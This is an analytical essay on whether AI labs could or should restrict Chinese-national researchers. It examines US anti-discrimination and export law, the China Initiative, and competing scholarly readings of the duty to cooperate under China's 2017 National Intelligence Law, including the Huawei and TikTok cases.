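The case of Sherry Chen, a Chinese American hydrologist at the National Weather Service, shows why someone might hesitate to talk to investigators. She had sent public information to a former classmate in China and referred him to a colleague, who reported her. Investigators asked when she had last seen the classmate. She said "I think 2011", but it was 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement. They later dropped the case, but her employer still moved to fire her. Yang also says faculty at the University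 of Cincinnati described FBI agents visiting their homes and asking them to inform on Chinese colleagues, with an implied threat if they refused.

In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. That is evidence of distrust, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who distrust the government report fewer approaches.

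A proponent could answer that someone who fears for their parents will stay silent however kind their employer is. The Cipher Brief columnist assumes this when arguing that foreign governments should suspect every Chinese citizen. But under that policy, a researcher who wanted to report a threat would expect to be punished. Whatever its hiring rules, a lab could weaken this objection by promising that nobody will lose their job for reporting an approach.

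### The China Initiative as a precedent

Critics usually cite the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department began in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage for the Chinese government. Yang says it drifted towards scientists who merely had a "nexus to China", many of whom had failed to disclose Chinese ties to their universities or funders. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the programme's cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

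The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said the programme had contributed to a harmful perception of bias, but he did not concede that prosecutors were prejudiced. The department continued to pursue Chinese espionage. Defenders can fairly add that prosecuting a professor over paperwork is very different from deciding who may copy a frontier model, because a lab can restrict someone's access without accusing them of a crime.

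The precedent is better evidence of how a search for spies can widen. In July 2025 a House committee approved language that would in effect have revived the programme, and 82 civil rights and Asian American groups asked lawmakers to remove it, according to AASF's *About Asian American Scholar Forum*. AASF (2025) reported that more than 1,000 university faculty and six Nobel laureates also objected. At the June 2026 hearing, one witness called for stripping 1.5 million Chinese Americans of their citizenship, according to AASF (2026). Someone can favour restricting only Chinese nationals without accepting any of that, but Chinese Americans have some reason to doubt that the suspicion will stay limited to Chinese nationals.

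### What employment law allows

A lab that decided for itself to stop hiring Chinese nationals would run into two federal laws.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin in hiring, firing, pay and working conditions, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*. It applies to most private employers with at least 15 employees, according to the law firm Proskauer. Title VII generally allows employers to require US citizenship, which is different from national origin. But it prohibits such a requirement when the "purpose or effect" is to discriminate by national origin, under the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulation *Citizenship requirements* (2014). A rule against Chinese citizens alone is probably easier to challenge than a rule against all foreigners, because nearly everyone it excludes has the same national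 origin.

The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring or firing. This protection, set out in the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not ordinary work-visa holders. Permanent residents can lose it if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may also prefer a US citizen to an equally qualified foreigner.

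| Person | National-origin protection | Citizenship-status protection | Employer may need an export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on a work visa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese national with a green card | Yes | Yes, but it can lapse | No |
| US citizen born in China | Yes | Yes | No |

(Visa holders may have other protections. Some courts, for example, have let noncitizens sue private employers under a civil rights law from the Reconstruction era.)

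Both laws have exceptions that matter to a frontier lab. An employer may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Under the U.S. Code (2010), Title VII has a national security exception for jobs subject to a security programme under a statute or executive order. Neither exception covers an employer acting only on its own concerns about China.

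Export controls are a narrower exception than employers sometimes think. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells companies not to cite export rules as a reason to limit jobs to particular citizenships, because those rules don't govern hiring. An employer may still need a licence before a visa holder sees controlled technology, and according to Just Security, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals under the arms-export rules. A lab may therefore have to keep a Chinese visa holder out of certain weapons-related tests, but that doesn't justify refusing to hire Chinese people for other work.

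The Justice Department enforces these limits. In a settlement over export checks, General Motors had to stop requiring green-card holders to show foreign passports, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 Whirlpool agreed to pay $125,000 in penalties and set up a $100,000 back-pay fund after demanding unnecessary documents from noncitizens, the department announced. The EEOC also warns that an employer may not subject only particular ethnic groups to heightened security checks. A lab can examine the foreign ties of everyone who handles model weights, but it can't examine only people with Chinese names.

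The government could give labs the legal basis they now lack for excluding foreign staff. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic required a licence for any release of two of its models to a foreign person. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic cut off its foreign staff to comply with the order, which is very different from choosing to exclude them.

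Without such an order, companies may find it awkward to answer the senators' April question about which roles they close to Chinese nationals, because a company that named any could be admitting to discrimination.

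## What the National Intelligence Law says

Article 7 imposes a duty but no penalty. The penalty is in Article 28, which punishes people who "obstruct" (阻碍) intelligence work, but the law does not define obstruction. One has to read most of the other articles too to work out what a Chinese citizen risks by refusing the MSS.

### Purpose, duty and rights

Article 2 says that intelligence work should inform major national decisions and help prevent and reduce risks to national security. The amended text from the National People's Congress lists the interests at stake, including state power, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and the state's "other major interests". This article binds only the services, and it hardly restricts them. An American lab's training methods, for example, would fit easily under "economic and social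 development". Commenting on similar wording in the draft, Amnesty International's *China Submission to the NPC Standing Committee’s Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) objected that it "could conceivably cover anything of interest" to the services. Tanner contrasts it with Executive Order 12333, the American order on intelligence activities, which defines its terms in detail and limits what agencies may do with information about Americans.

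Under Article 7, "any organization and citizen shall [应当]" support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" (依法). They must also keep secret whatever they know about that work. The state promises to protect those who help. Scholars disagree about how much "in accordance with law" limits the duty.

The secrecy half of Article 7 gets much less attention than the first half, but it matters to employers. A Chinese researcher in California who tells their lab's security team about an approach from the MSS has arguably broken Chinese law. Article 29 sets the same penalty for leaks as for obstruction, but it covers only "state secrets" related to intelligence work, which is narrower than the "intelligence work secrets" in Article 7. The narrower wording may not offer much protection, since Amnesty points out that China defines state secrets vaguely and often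 uses the category to punish activists.

Article 8 requires the intelligence services to work in accordance with law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. A citizen could cite this article when refusing an improper request, but it provides no means of enforcement.

### What the services may do and ask for

Article 10 lets the services use "necessary" methods, means and channels, in accordance with law, to do intelligence work inside and outside China. It is the clearest evidence in the text that the law concerns foreign operations as well as domestic security. It imposes no duty on anyone else, including citizens abroad. No article settles whether the duty in Article 7 applies to citizens overseas.

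Article 11 is the only article that describes what the intelligence services must collect. To help prevent, stop or punish acts that harm China's security or interests, they must gather information about such acts when foreigners carry out, direct or fund them, or collude in them with people in China. An American company's model weights don't obviously belong in this category. Scholars also disagree about whether Article 11 limits the rest of the law or just sets one task among several.

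Articles 12 and 14 both deal with getting help from outsiders, but their wording differs. Under Article 12, the services may "establish cooperative relationships" with individuals and organizations and commission them to do related work. This article best fits the recruitment of an agent. It covers "individuals", so the recruit could be a foreigner. Its wording describes an agreement, and nothing in it obliges anyone to accept.

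Article 14 allows the services, when working in accordance with law, to ask relevant state bodies, organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The verb for "ask", 要求, can mean "request" or "require", and Tanner translates it as "demand". Together with Article 7, Article 14 gives an officer a legal basis for telling citizens they have to help. Neither article attaches a consequence to refusal. The word "necessary" might limit what an officer can ask for, but the law doesn't require the officer to show that the help is necessary.

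Articles 16 to 18 give officers more concrete powers:

- Under Article 16, officers who have approval and show identification may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and other items.
- Under Article 17, they may use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. They must return them afterwards, pay the costs and compensate for any damage.
- Under Article 18, they may ask customs and border authorities to let people or goods through without inspection.

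Articles 16 and 17 apply to "individuals", so they cover foreigners in China as well as citizens. Tanner notes that the law gives people no right to refuse to answer questions or hand things over. He adds that Chinese criminal procedure offers no right to silence either, though it is unclear whether an intelligence interview counts as the same kind of questioning. In practice, these powers end at China's border. An MSS officer who showed identification at an office in San Francisco and asked for files would probably be arrested. Article 18 could help someone bring a hard drive into China, but it has no effect on getting the drive out of the United States.

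### What helpers get

The law is rather generous to people who help the intelligence services. Besides the general promise in Article 7, Article 9 provides for honours and rewards for major contributions. Article 23 covers officers and people who have "cooperative relationships" with the services. If their work puts them or their close relatives in physical danger, the authorities must protect or "rescue" (营救) them. Article 24 provides for resettlement, and Article 25 for support after injury or death and compensation for property lost through helping.

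These duties all fall on the state. The word "rescue" suggests the drafters were thinking of people who get into trouble while working secretly, perhaps abroad.

Article 23 is also the only article that mentions relatives. The law does not authorize anyone to punish, question or restrict a person's family because that person refused to help, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or infringe citizens' lawful rights. The methods that the Harris brothers' sources described, such as withholding healthcare and imprisoning relatives, therefore have no basis in this statute, and any officers who use them are relying on other powers or breaking the law.

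### Complaints and penalties

Under Article 27, any person or organization may report officers who abuse their powers. The body that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. Under Article 31, officers who abuse their powers can be disciplined or prosecuted.

On paper, this gives a citizen a way to challenge an improper demand. But a complaint doesn't suspend the demand, and the law contains no procedure for asking a court to block it. Tanner thinks companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, whereas American companies have gone to federal court to challenge secret demands for information. Amnesty had a similar worry about the draft law. It argued that people would not know where to complain, or about what, because the draft did not explain which service had which powers.

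Article 28 applies to anyone who, in violation of the law, obstructs the services or their officers in lawful intelligence work. There are four possible consequences:

1. The service recommends that the relevant institution, usually the person's employer, discipline them.
2. The police or state security organs issue a warning.
3. They detain the person for up to 15 days.
4. If the obstruction is a crime, prosecutors pursue it under criminal law.

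The detention is administrative, meaning the authorities impose it without a trial. Amnesty regards all such detention for security purposes as arbitrary.

It is unclear whether a citizen who refuses to help has "obstructed" intelligence work. Tanner observes that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate. On a narrow reading, obstruction means active interference, such as hiding files or warning a target. On a broad reading, it also includes refusing to provide "necessary" help, because the refusal prevents the work from going ahead. The wording permits both readings, and the police and state security organs are the first to apply it.

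The criminal penalties are in a separate statute, China's Criminal Law, which makes it an offence to deliberately obstruct state security or police officers in national security work. Obstruction without violence or threats is a crime only if the consequences are serious, and the maximum sentence is three years. The Criminal Law also applies to Chinese citizens who commit crimes abroad, but it lets the authorities drop a case if the maximum sentence for the offence is three years or less.

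The penalties in this law are therefore fairly remote for a Chinese researcher at an American lab. The MSS can't realistically recommend that OpenAI discipline an employee for refusing to spy on the company, and the police can't detain someone who stays in California. They can detain a researcher who goes home to see their parents, but 15 days in detention is a much smaller threat than others the state could make.

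### From the draft to the final law

The legislature handled the bill with unusual secrecy. The State Council, China's cabinet, submitted it, and Chen Wenqing presented it to the Standing Committee, according to *25th Session Watch Pt. 2*, a post on NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation. Chen was then head of the MSS, one of the main services the law would empower. For four days after he presented the bill, state media reported neither its contents nor what lawmakers had said about it.

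The Standing Committee published a draft on 16 May 2017 and invited comments until 4 June, according to the law firm Jones Day's *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is On Its Way* (2017). NPC Observer lists no other draft released for public comment. The final version passed three weeks after the deadline, so the public saw the changes only once it was law.

The best-known change is in who the duty covers. Article 6 of the draft applied it to government agencies, the armed forces, political parties, social groups, enterprises and other organizations, as well as citizens. Article 7 of the final law replaced this list with "any organization and citizen". Tanner sees this as a concession because it removed the explicit mention of enterprises, but he doubts that it gives foreign businesses much relief. An enterprise is still an organization, and officers can approach its staff as citizens.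 He also notes that nothing limits the duty to *Chinese* organizations, so a foreign company with an office in Shanghai could come under it.

Jones Day describes a draft article under which foreigners could be held legally liable for conduct in China that harmed the country's security or interests. The final law has no such article, though foreigners can still be prosecuted for espionage under other Chinese laws.

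The final law kept some of what critics had objected to in the draft. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Draft Intelligence Law Portends Further Squeeze on China’s Civil Society* (2017) warned that the draft would let agents overseas use "the necessary means", and Article 10 of the final law uses very similar words. The draft already punished obstruction with up to 15 days' detention. Tanner and Amnesty complained that the drafters had left the main concepts vague, and the final text does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work".

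The 2018 amendment was administrative and only added two departments to the resettlement duties in Article 24. China had just reorganized its government, and the Standing Committee updated six laws in one decision.

The law does not seem to have been amended since 2018. A Japanese translation of the National People's Congress text, which Japan's trade promotion agency last updated in March 2026, lists no later amendments. China doesn't appear to have published implementing rules for the law either. It did issue such rules for the Counter-Espionage Law in December 2017, according to the Government of Canada. The lack of published rules matters because seven articles of the intelligence law, including those on recruiting helpers, questioning people and requisitioning property, refer to "relevant state provisions". Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might keep the detailed rules secret or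 circulate them only internally. If they did, the public text is only part of the law that officers work with.

### Who counts as a citizen

China's 1982 constitution makes everyone with Chinese nationality a citizen, no matter how long they have lived abroad. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law contains no exception for green-card holders or others who have settled overseas.

The Nationality Law of 1980 determines who has Chinese nationality. Article 3 rules out dual nationality. Article 9 ends Chinese nationality only for people who have settled abroad and voluntarily taken another nationality, so Beijing may still consider someone Chinese if they obtained a foreign passport without settling abroad. Current state officials and serving soldiers cannot give up their nationality.

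Under Article 5 of China's Nationality Law, a child born abroad to a Chinese parent is normally Chinese, unless the child acquires a foreign nationality at birth and has a Chinese parent who has settled abroad. A girl born in Boston to two Chinese graduate students on temporary visas is a US citizen and may also be a Chinese citizen. She might now be old enough to work at an AI lab, where her employer would see only an American passport.

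Under a 1996 interpretation by the Standing Committee, ethnic Chinese residents of Hong Kong who were born there or in mainland China are Chinese nationals even if they hold foreign passports, which Beijing treats as travel documents. They stop being Chinese nationals only if they formally declare a change of nationality to the Hong Kong authorities.

The case of Gui Minhai shows that a foreign passport may offer little protection once someone is in Chinese custody. Gui was born in Ningbo, became a Swedish citizen in the 1990s and later published gossipy books in Hong Kong about China's leaders. In October 2015 he disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand, and three months later he appeared on Chinese state television as a prisoner. The authorities released him from prison in 2017 but kept him in China. In January 2018 plainclothes officers took him off a train while he was travelling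 with two Swedish diplomats.

In February 2020 a court in Ningbo sentenced Gui to ten years in prison for illegally providing intelligence to people overseas. The court also said that he had applied in 2018 to restore his Chinese citizenship. Under the Nationality Law, former citizens who regain Chinese nationality cannot keep their foreign one. So by the court's account Gui was no longer Swedish, and Swedish diplomats had no right to see him. Sweden did not accept this. Gui was under the authorities' control in 2018, which makes it hard to believe that he applied freely.

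Gui's case shows that Chinese authorities have been willing to treat a naturalized European as a Chinese citizen. But it did not involve Article 7, and nobody accused him of refusing to help the intelligence services. He was also a publisher whose books angered the leadership, so his treatment is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer with an American passport should expect on a visit home.

### The same duty in other laws

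Chinese citizens already had to assist the security services before 2017. The constitution obliges them to safeguard the country's security, honour and interests. The State Security Law of 1993, since repealed, required citizens and organizations to assist state security work. According to the National People's Congress text, the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 repeated the constitutional duty and provided protection for people who helped.

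The closest parallel is Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law, which DigiChina has published in English. Article 77 requires citizens and organizations to report leads about activities that endanger national security, to provide evidence truthfully, and to give "necessary" support and assistance to the state security organs, the police and the relevant military bodies. These are the same three branches that do intelligence work under the 2017 law. Article 13 of the 2015 law says that anyone who fails in their national security duties will bear legal responsibility, but it leaves the penalties to other laws.

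Even without Article 7, citizens would still have to assist the services under Article 77. Tanner argues that the main change in 2017 was a shift from defence to offence. The earlier laws mostly required people to help protect China from spies and other threats, while Article 7 requires them to support intelligence work in general, which can include spying on others.

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets clearer penalties. Article 8 requires every citizen and organization to support and assist counter-espionage work, in nearly the same words as Article 7 of the intelligence law. Article 32 requires people to answer truthfully and says they "must not refuse" when state security officers investigate espionage or collect evidence. Two kinds of refusal carry specific penalties. Under Article 59, anyone who refuses to hand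 over data faces punishment under the Data Security Law, which allows fines of up to 500,000 yuan. Under Article 60, anyone who knows about another person's espionage crime and refuses to give information about it faces a warning or up to ten days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 30,000 yuan.

Article 60 of the Counter-Espionage Law lists deliberate obstruction as a separate offence from refusal. The 2014 version also dealt with the two in separate articles, so the drafters of the National Intelligence Law had a recent model for punishing refusal and didn't copy it. That is a good reason to think that Article 28 of the intelligence law does not cover a citizen who simply declines to help. The argument is weaker, however, because the police or the MSS, rather than a court, first decide who has obstructed them.

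## How legal scholars read the duty to cooperate

The Chinese government accepts that Article 7 creates a duty. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that organizations and citizens had to assist national intelligence work. He added that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad, as the Financial Times journalist Yuan Yang reported in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (2019). Lawyers and scholars disagree about what the duty covers, whether it applies to a citizen in California, and what the state may do to someone who refuses.

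### From defence to offence

Tanner set out the broad reading within a month of the law's passage. He started from Article 4 of the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, which required citizens not to harm national security and organizations to "prevent and stop" espionage. An ordinary person could comply with that law by keeping secrets and staying away from foreign spies. Tanner argued that under the intelligence law, people have "affirmative legal responsibilities" to give the services access, cooperation or support for their own intelligence gathering.

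Tanner's reading has good support in the law's text. Under Article 2, the purpose of intelligence work is to inform national decisions, and Tanner connects this to the "comprehensive" concept of national security that Xi Jinping introduced in 2014, which covers economic, technological and cultural affairs. China's leaders make decisions about all of these, so the intelligence services may want information from people who pose no threat to China. But the law was less of a break with the past than "from defence to offence" suggests, since Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law already required citizens to support the same services.

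Tanner also wrote mainly about the duties of citizens, companies and organizations "operating in China". He thought companies might suffer most if officials used the intelligence law together with the Cybersecurity Law, which gives officials much more specific access to networks and data. He did not ask whether a Chinese engineer at an American company in the United States has the same duty. The NCSC, the American counterintelligence office, repeats the word "affirmative" in its summary of the law and says the responsibilities also fall on foreign entities, including American ones.

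### Citizens outside China

Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) makes the most detailed case that the duty extends abroad. The Swedish law firm examined whether the law treats companies with a Chinese parent differently from those with a foreign parent, which required it to also consider individual citizens.

The firm concluded that the intelligence law "could be construed to apply" to Chinese citizens living outside China. It reasoned that Article 7 applies to citizens, and Chinese citizenship doesn't depend on where a person lives. It also noted that the intelligence law, unlike the Cybersecurity Law, isn't limited to activity within China's territory. Citing the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to international law on cyber operations, the firm added that international law allows a state to make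 rules for its nationals abroad.

Mannheimer Swartling then applied this to employees, concluding that a foreign company with no Chinese parent would not come under the law, but that Chinese citizens who work for it outside China "would technically be subject" to it. The firm noted that these employees might often break local law if they cooperated with Chinese intelligence. A Chinese researcher at an American lab is in almost exactly this position, and the firm's analysis supports the broad reading better than anything in Tanner's article.

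The firm also heavily qualified its reading. It read an English version of the law literally and interpreted it using principles of international law. It states on the first page that the report does not interpret the law under the Chinese domestic legal system. It did not examine what the duty requires anyone to do or offer the report as a formal legal opinion. A Chinese court or ministry might read the same article quite differently.

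The comparison with the Cybersecurity Law is weaker evidence than it seems. Chinese legislators sometimes specify that a law stops at the border, but they sometimes specify that it applies abroad, as in the Criminal Law, which expressly covers crimes that citizens commit abroad. The National Intelligence Law contains neither kind of provision. The firm also compared Article 7 with an article of the National Security Law that refers to "Citizens of the People's Republic of China". It found "all citizens" noticeably broader, but still concluded that "citizens" in Article 7 means Chinese citizens. The closest parallel in the National Security Law, Article 77, also refers simply to citizens and organizations.

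Some people argue that Article 10 extends the Article 7 duty to Chinese citizens abroad, because it lets the intelligence services work "domestically and abroad". In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament read both articles to a witness as proof that the law compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad". But Article 10 is about where the services may operate, and citizens in China can help with operations abroad. For example, a bank clerk in Shanghai who sets up an account for an officer's trip to Toronto has assisted foreign intelligence work. Article 10 makes it more plausible that the drafters also wanted help from citizens overseas, but it doesn't impose a duty on them.

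Some later writers have been less cautious than the Swedish firm. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre on China, states as fact that the law is extraterritorial and therefore covers citizens living abroad. Carlsson also thinks relatives or property in China matter more in practice than citizenship.

The broad reading of "citizens" is probably right. Article 7 does not exempt citizens who live abroad, and a state that wants intelligence from other countries has little reason to exempt them. But international law gives a state much more freedom to regulate its nationals abroad than to send police after them.

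### Gu Bin and defensive intelligence

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law in the Financial Times. He wrote that Article 7 does not authorize "pre-emptive spying" and that national intelligence work "must be defensive". If he is right, Chinese citizens might have to help the state catch foreign spies but would have no duty to spy for it.

Gu can point to Article 11, which sounds defensive because it has the services collect information about foreign-linked acts that harm China, to prevent or punish them. But nothing in Article 2 or Article 10 limits intelligence work to defence, and the law never uses the word.

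A defensive duty could also cause problems for an employer. Suppose an American AI company lobbies for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. An MSS officer could easily describe this as foreign conduct that harms China's interests, and ask a Chinese employee what the company has been telling officials in Washington. That is the kind of information Article 11 describes. Gu's reading would protect the company's model weights, but the employee could still have to inform on colleagues.

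In The Diplomat (2019), columnist Bonnie Girard contrasted Gu's view with Tanner's but thought the difference mattered little. Girard likened the duty to Mao's call for Chinese people to inform on one another, and argued that turning the public into "citizen spies" endangers Chinese society more than the threats the law addresses. This argument is about policy, so it doesn't help decide whether Gu or Tanner read the law correctly.

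### The opinion written for Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had a commercial reason to want a narrow reading of the duty to cooperate. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, was considering a rule that would stop carriers from spending federal subsidies on suppliers the agency judged a security threat. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the FCC that May.

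Yuan Yang put four of Zhong Lun's claims to other lawyers. One was that Huawei has no duty to build backdoors (hidden ways into a network) because no law empowers the authorities to demand them. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this "disingenuous". He said that Chinese law may not mention backdoors, but it doesn't define the limits of "cooperation" either, and that Zhong Lun had not explained what Huawei does have to do. Zhong Lun replied that the law doesn't compel "malicious activities", which would violate the constitution's protection of privacy.

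Zhong Lun also claimed that the law has safeguards, since intelligence officers may not force a company to act against its legitimate interests. But Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse" a request. Another partner at a Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, said there is no way to litigate such a refusal in China. Zhong Lun also argued that the authorities may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. Yuan Yang answered that the authorities have cited "national security" to investigate people as varied as NGO workers and Chinese staff of foreign media.

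Zhong Lun's most important claim for an AI lab is that Huawei's employees outside China "are not subject to the territorial jurisdiction" of the law. A state can claim authority over people because they are on its territory or because they are its citizens. Zhong Lun's claim could therefore be true of every Huawei employee in California, even if the Chinese citizens among them owe the duty because of their nationality, as Mannheimer Swartling thought. Read literally, the two firms' statements don't contradict each other. Huawei needed the stronger claim that the law does not apply to its employees abroad at all, which Zhong Lun's statement about territory doesn't establish.

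Paul Haswell, a partner at Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, called the question a "red herring". He told Yuan Yang that, regardless of the law, someone who refuses a request from the Chinese state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

Zhong Lun may also have been constrained in what it could write. *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, reports that one of the opinion's two authors belonged to the Communist Party and that the firm's managing partner was its deputy Party secretary. It adds that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk losing their licences, going to prison or being tortured. The analysis may still be correct, but a Chinese firm could hardly have submitted the opposite conclusion to an American regulator.

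Huawei tried to strengthen the opinion by having Clifford Chance, a London law firm, review it. Clifford Chance said that Zhong Lun had provided "a sound analysis", but that Clifford Chance was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis saw the review and found an explicit warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's executive in Poland nevertheless presented the material as "independent legal opinions".

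The fullest reply came from Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, who wrote more than ten single-spaced pages on Zhong Lun's opinion and found it unconvincing. He also read the Clifford Chance review, which broadly agreed with Zhong Lun, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. In comments reproduced in the online article *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, Clarke objected that the laws leave open what provincial and local governments might demand. His more basic objection was that law does not constrain the Chinese state, which can put many kinds of pressure on a company or a person besides prosecution.

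In May 2019, Huawei again told the FCC that Chinese law does not allow technology companies to spy on American ones, as Griffis (2019) reported in *Huawei Says Chinese Law Limits Network 'Cooperation'*.

### Daum's essay

Jeremy Daum has made the most careful case for a narrow reading, and he was not defending a client. According to The Wire China, he lived in China for many years and founded China Law Translate, a website that publishes Chinese laws in English. The title of his 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, summarizes his two-part argument.

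Daum doubts that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make people actively gather or share information. The words "support, assist and cooperate" could describe something much more passive, such as letting officers into a building or answering their questions. This reading fits the powers in Articles 16 and 17 well. It fits Article 12, on recruiting helpers, less well, but Daum can reply that active spying under that article is voluntary.

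Daum also stresses that the law provides no way to enforce Article 7, because its chapter on "legal responsibility" punishes only obstruction and does not mention the duty to cooperate. He explains this by pointing to Article 277 of the Criminal Law, which already made it an offence to obstruct officials of any state body. Police can impose lighter penalties for less serious obstruction under a separate law on public order.

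Daum's best evidence that refusal is different from obstruction comes from the December 2017 implementing rules for the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law. Daum writes that under those rules, the authorities could punish a failure to assist only if it amounted to intentional obstruction or involved violence or threats. Clarke (2026) quotes this passage of Daum's essay at length in *No, New York Times*, a post on his legal blog.

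This is useful evidence because the rules dealt with the same ministry and a very similar duty only months after the intelligence law took effect. They suggest that a simple refusal is not automatically obstruction, but they also imply that some refusals are, and they leave the authorities to decide which. Clarke broadly agrees with Daum but is less sure on this point. Asked whether a simple refusal is enough, he answers "Maybe yes, maybe no."

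Daum also considers the phrase "in accordance with law" important. He thinks it may import limits from other statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which regulates how companies and public bodies handle personal data. If so, a company could not hand over its users' messages just because an intelligence officer asked for them. This particular limit would give an AI lab very little protection, since model weights and training methods are not personal information.

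The law never defines "intelligence", and Daum thinks Article 11 is the strongest clue to what the word means. If "intelligence" means only what that article describes, an unpublished method for training a model more cheaply would not count.

The difficulty with using Article 11 this way is that it belongs to the chapter on the services' powers, while Article 2, which describes the purpose of intelligence work, is among the general provisions that govern the whole law. It would be odd for a list of tasks to narrow a purpose stated earlier in the law. Contrary to Daum, the Government of Canada publication says the law makes clear that the agencies support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests. Article 11 is reasonable evidence of the drafters' main concerns, but weak evidence that they meant to rule out everything else.

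The second half of Daum's title matters more for an employer than the first. He concedes that Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces, regardless of the statutes, and that they can't rely on the courts for help. "Government power is simply insufficiently constrained by law," he writes, especially where state security is involved. People who cite Daum to show that a Chinese researcher could safely refuse the MSS overlook this part of his argument.

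### What a clearer text would settle

Some of these disagreements are about the meaning of words, and even lawyers who read Chinese fluently can disagree about them. The Standing Committee of China's legislature could settle them by issuing an interpretation, as it did for the Nationality Law in Hong Kong in 1996. It could clarify whether "citizens" includes those who live abroad, what "intelligence" means, and whether refusing to help counts as obstruction. It could also clarify the strength of the verb in Article 14 that China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, translates as "require".

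Daum reads the phrase "in accordance with law" as a possible source of limits. Clarke calls it standard boilerplate and says he can't imagine anyone escaping punishment by arguing that the intelligence work was unlawful. A new definition would not settle this disagreement, because Clarke expects an intelligence officer to prevail over a citizen who quotes the law.

The American legal scholar Jerome Cohen, in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, wrote that China's secret police are free to ignore any law when they find it desirable. Cory told the congressional commission on China that no independent judiciary can review the state's access to data, and that no rule requires the state to reveal when it has accessed data. He was talking about companies, but a citizen who wanted to challenge a request would have the same trouble finding an independent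 court.

Gu and Zhong Lun infer what the state can make people do from what its statutes allow, which assumes that the statutes bind the intelligence services. Neither Clarke nor Daum makes this assumption, so they reach the same practical conclusion despite disagreeing somewhat about the wording of the law. In expert testimony that he quotes in his 2026 post, Clarke says citizens know that the state can carry out threats with no legal basis, so the lack of a penalty in the law does not put them in a position to refuse.

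Clarke answers the question of whether the intelligence law matters with "Not really." His answer also weakens the argument that Article 7 is proof of danger.

### Huawei, TikTok and a businesswoman

Western governments have mostly adopted the broad reading anyway. According to Sinopsis, they do so because it is much easier to cite a Chinese statute in a public warning than to explain how the Communist Party exercises power or to release classified information about real incidents. The Czech cyber security authority cited the relevant Chinese legislation in its December 2018 warning about Huawei.

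In 2012, five years before Article 7 existed, a congressional investigation found that Chinese law appeared to oblige Huawei and its competitor ZTE to cooperate if the government wanted to use their systems for malicious purposes. In November 2019, the FCC barred carriers from using a major federal subsidy to buy Huawei equipment, according to *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a Congressional Research Service report.

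Zhong Lun's opinion, which Huawei commissioned for the FCC, did not persuade the agency. The FCC confirmed Huawei's designation as a security threat in June 2020. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, said that Huawei and ZTE were "broadly subject to Chinese law obligating them to cooperate" with the intelligence services, SecurityWeek reported. The agency also relied on the companies' ties to the Party and the military, and on weaknesses in their equipment. Huawei asked for a review, which the FCC denied that December (*Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2020).

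The same reading of Chinese law reached the US Supreme Court in the TikTok case. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the law that December, and the Supreme Court unanimously did the same in January 2025, as Lyons (2025) noted in *So, Are We Gonna Ban TikTok, Or…?*. The justices said Chinese laws require ByteDance to assist with intelligence work. They cited a House committee report for this and did not examine the competing readings of the statute. When TikTok argued that Beijing was unlikely to use the company in this way, they deferred to the government's judgement of the risk.

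The decision is therefore a strong authority on American law but a weak one on what Chinese law means. It also concerned a company whose parent has its headquarters, executives and much of its staff in China, where the authorities can reach them. *TikTok* (2024), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, described China's power over companies based there as both "legal and extra-legal". Neither the FCC nor the Supreme Court had to decide what Chinese law requires of a Chinese citizen living in the United States, or whether such a person is likely to comply.

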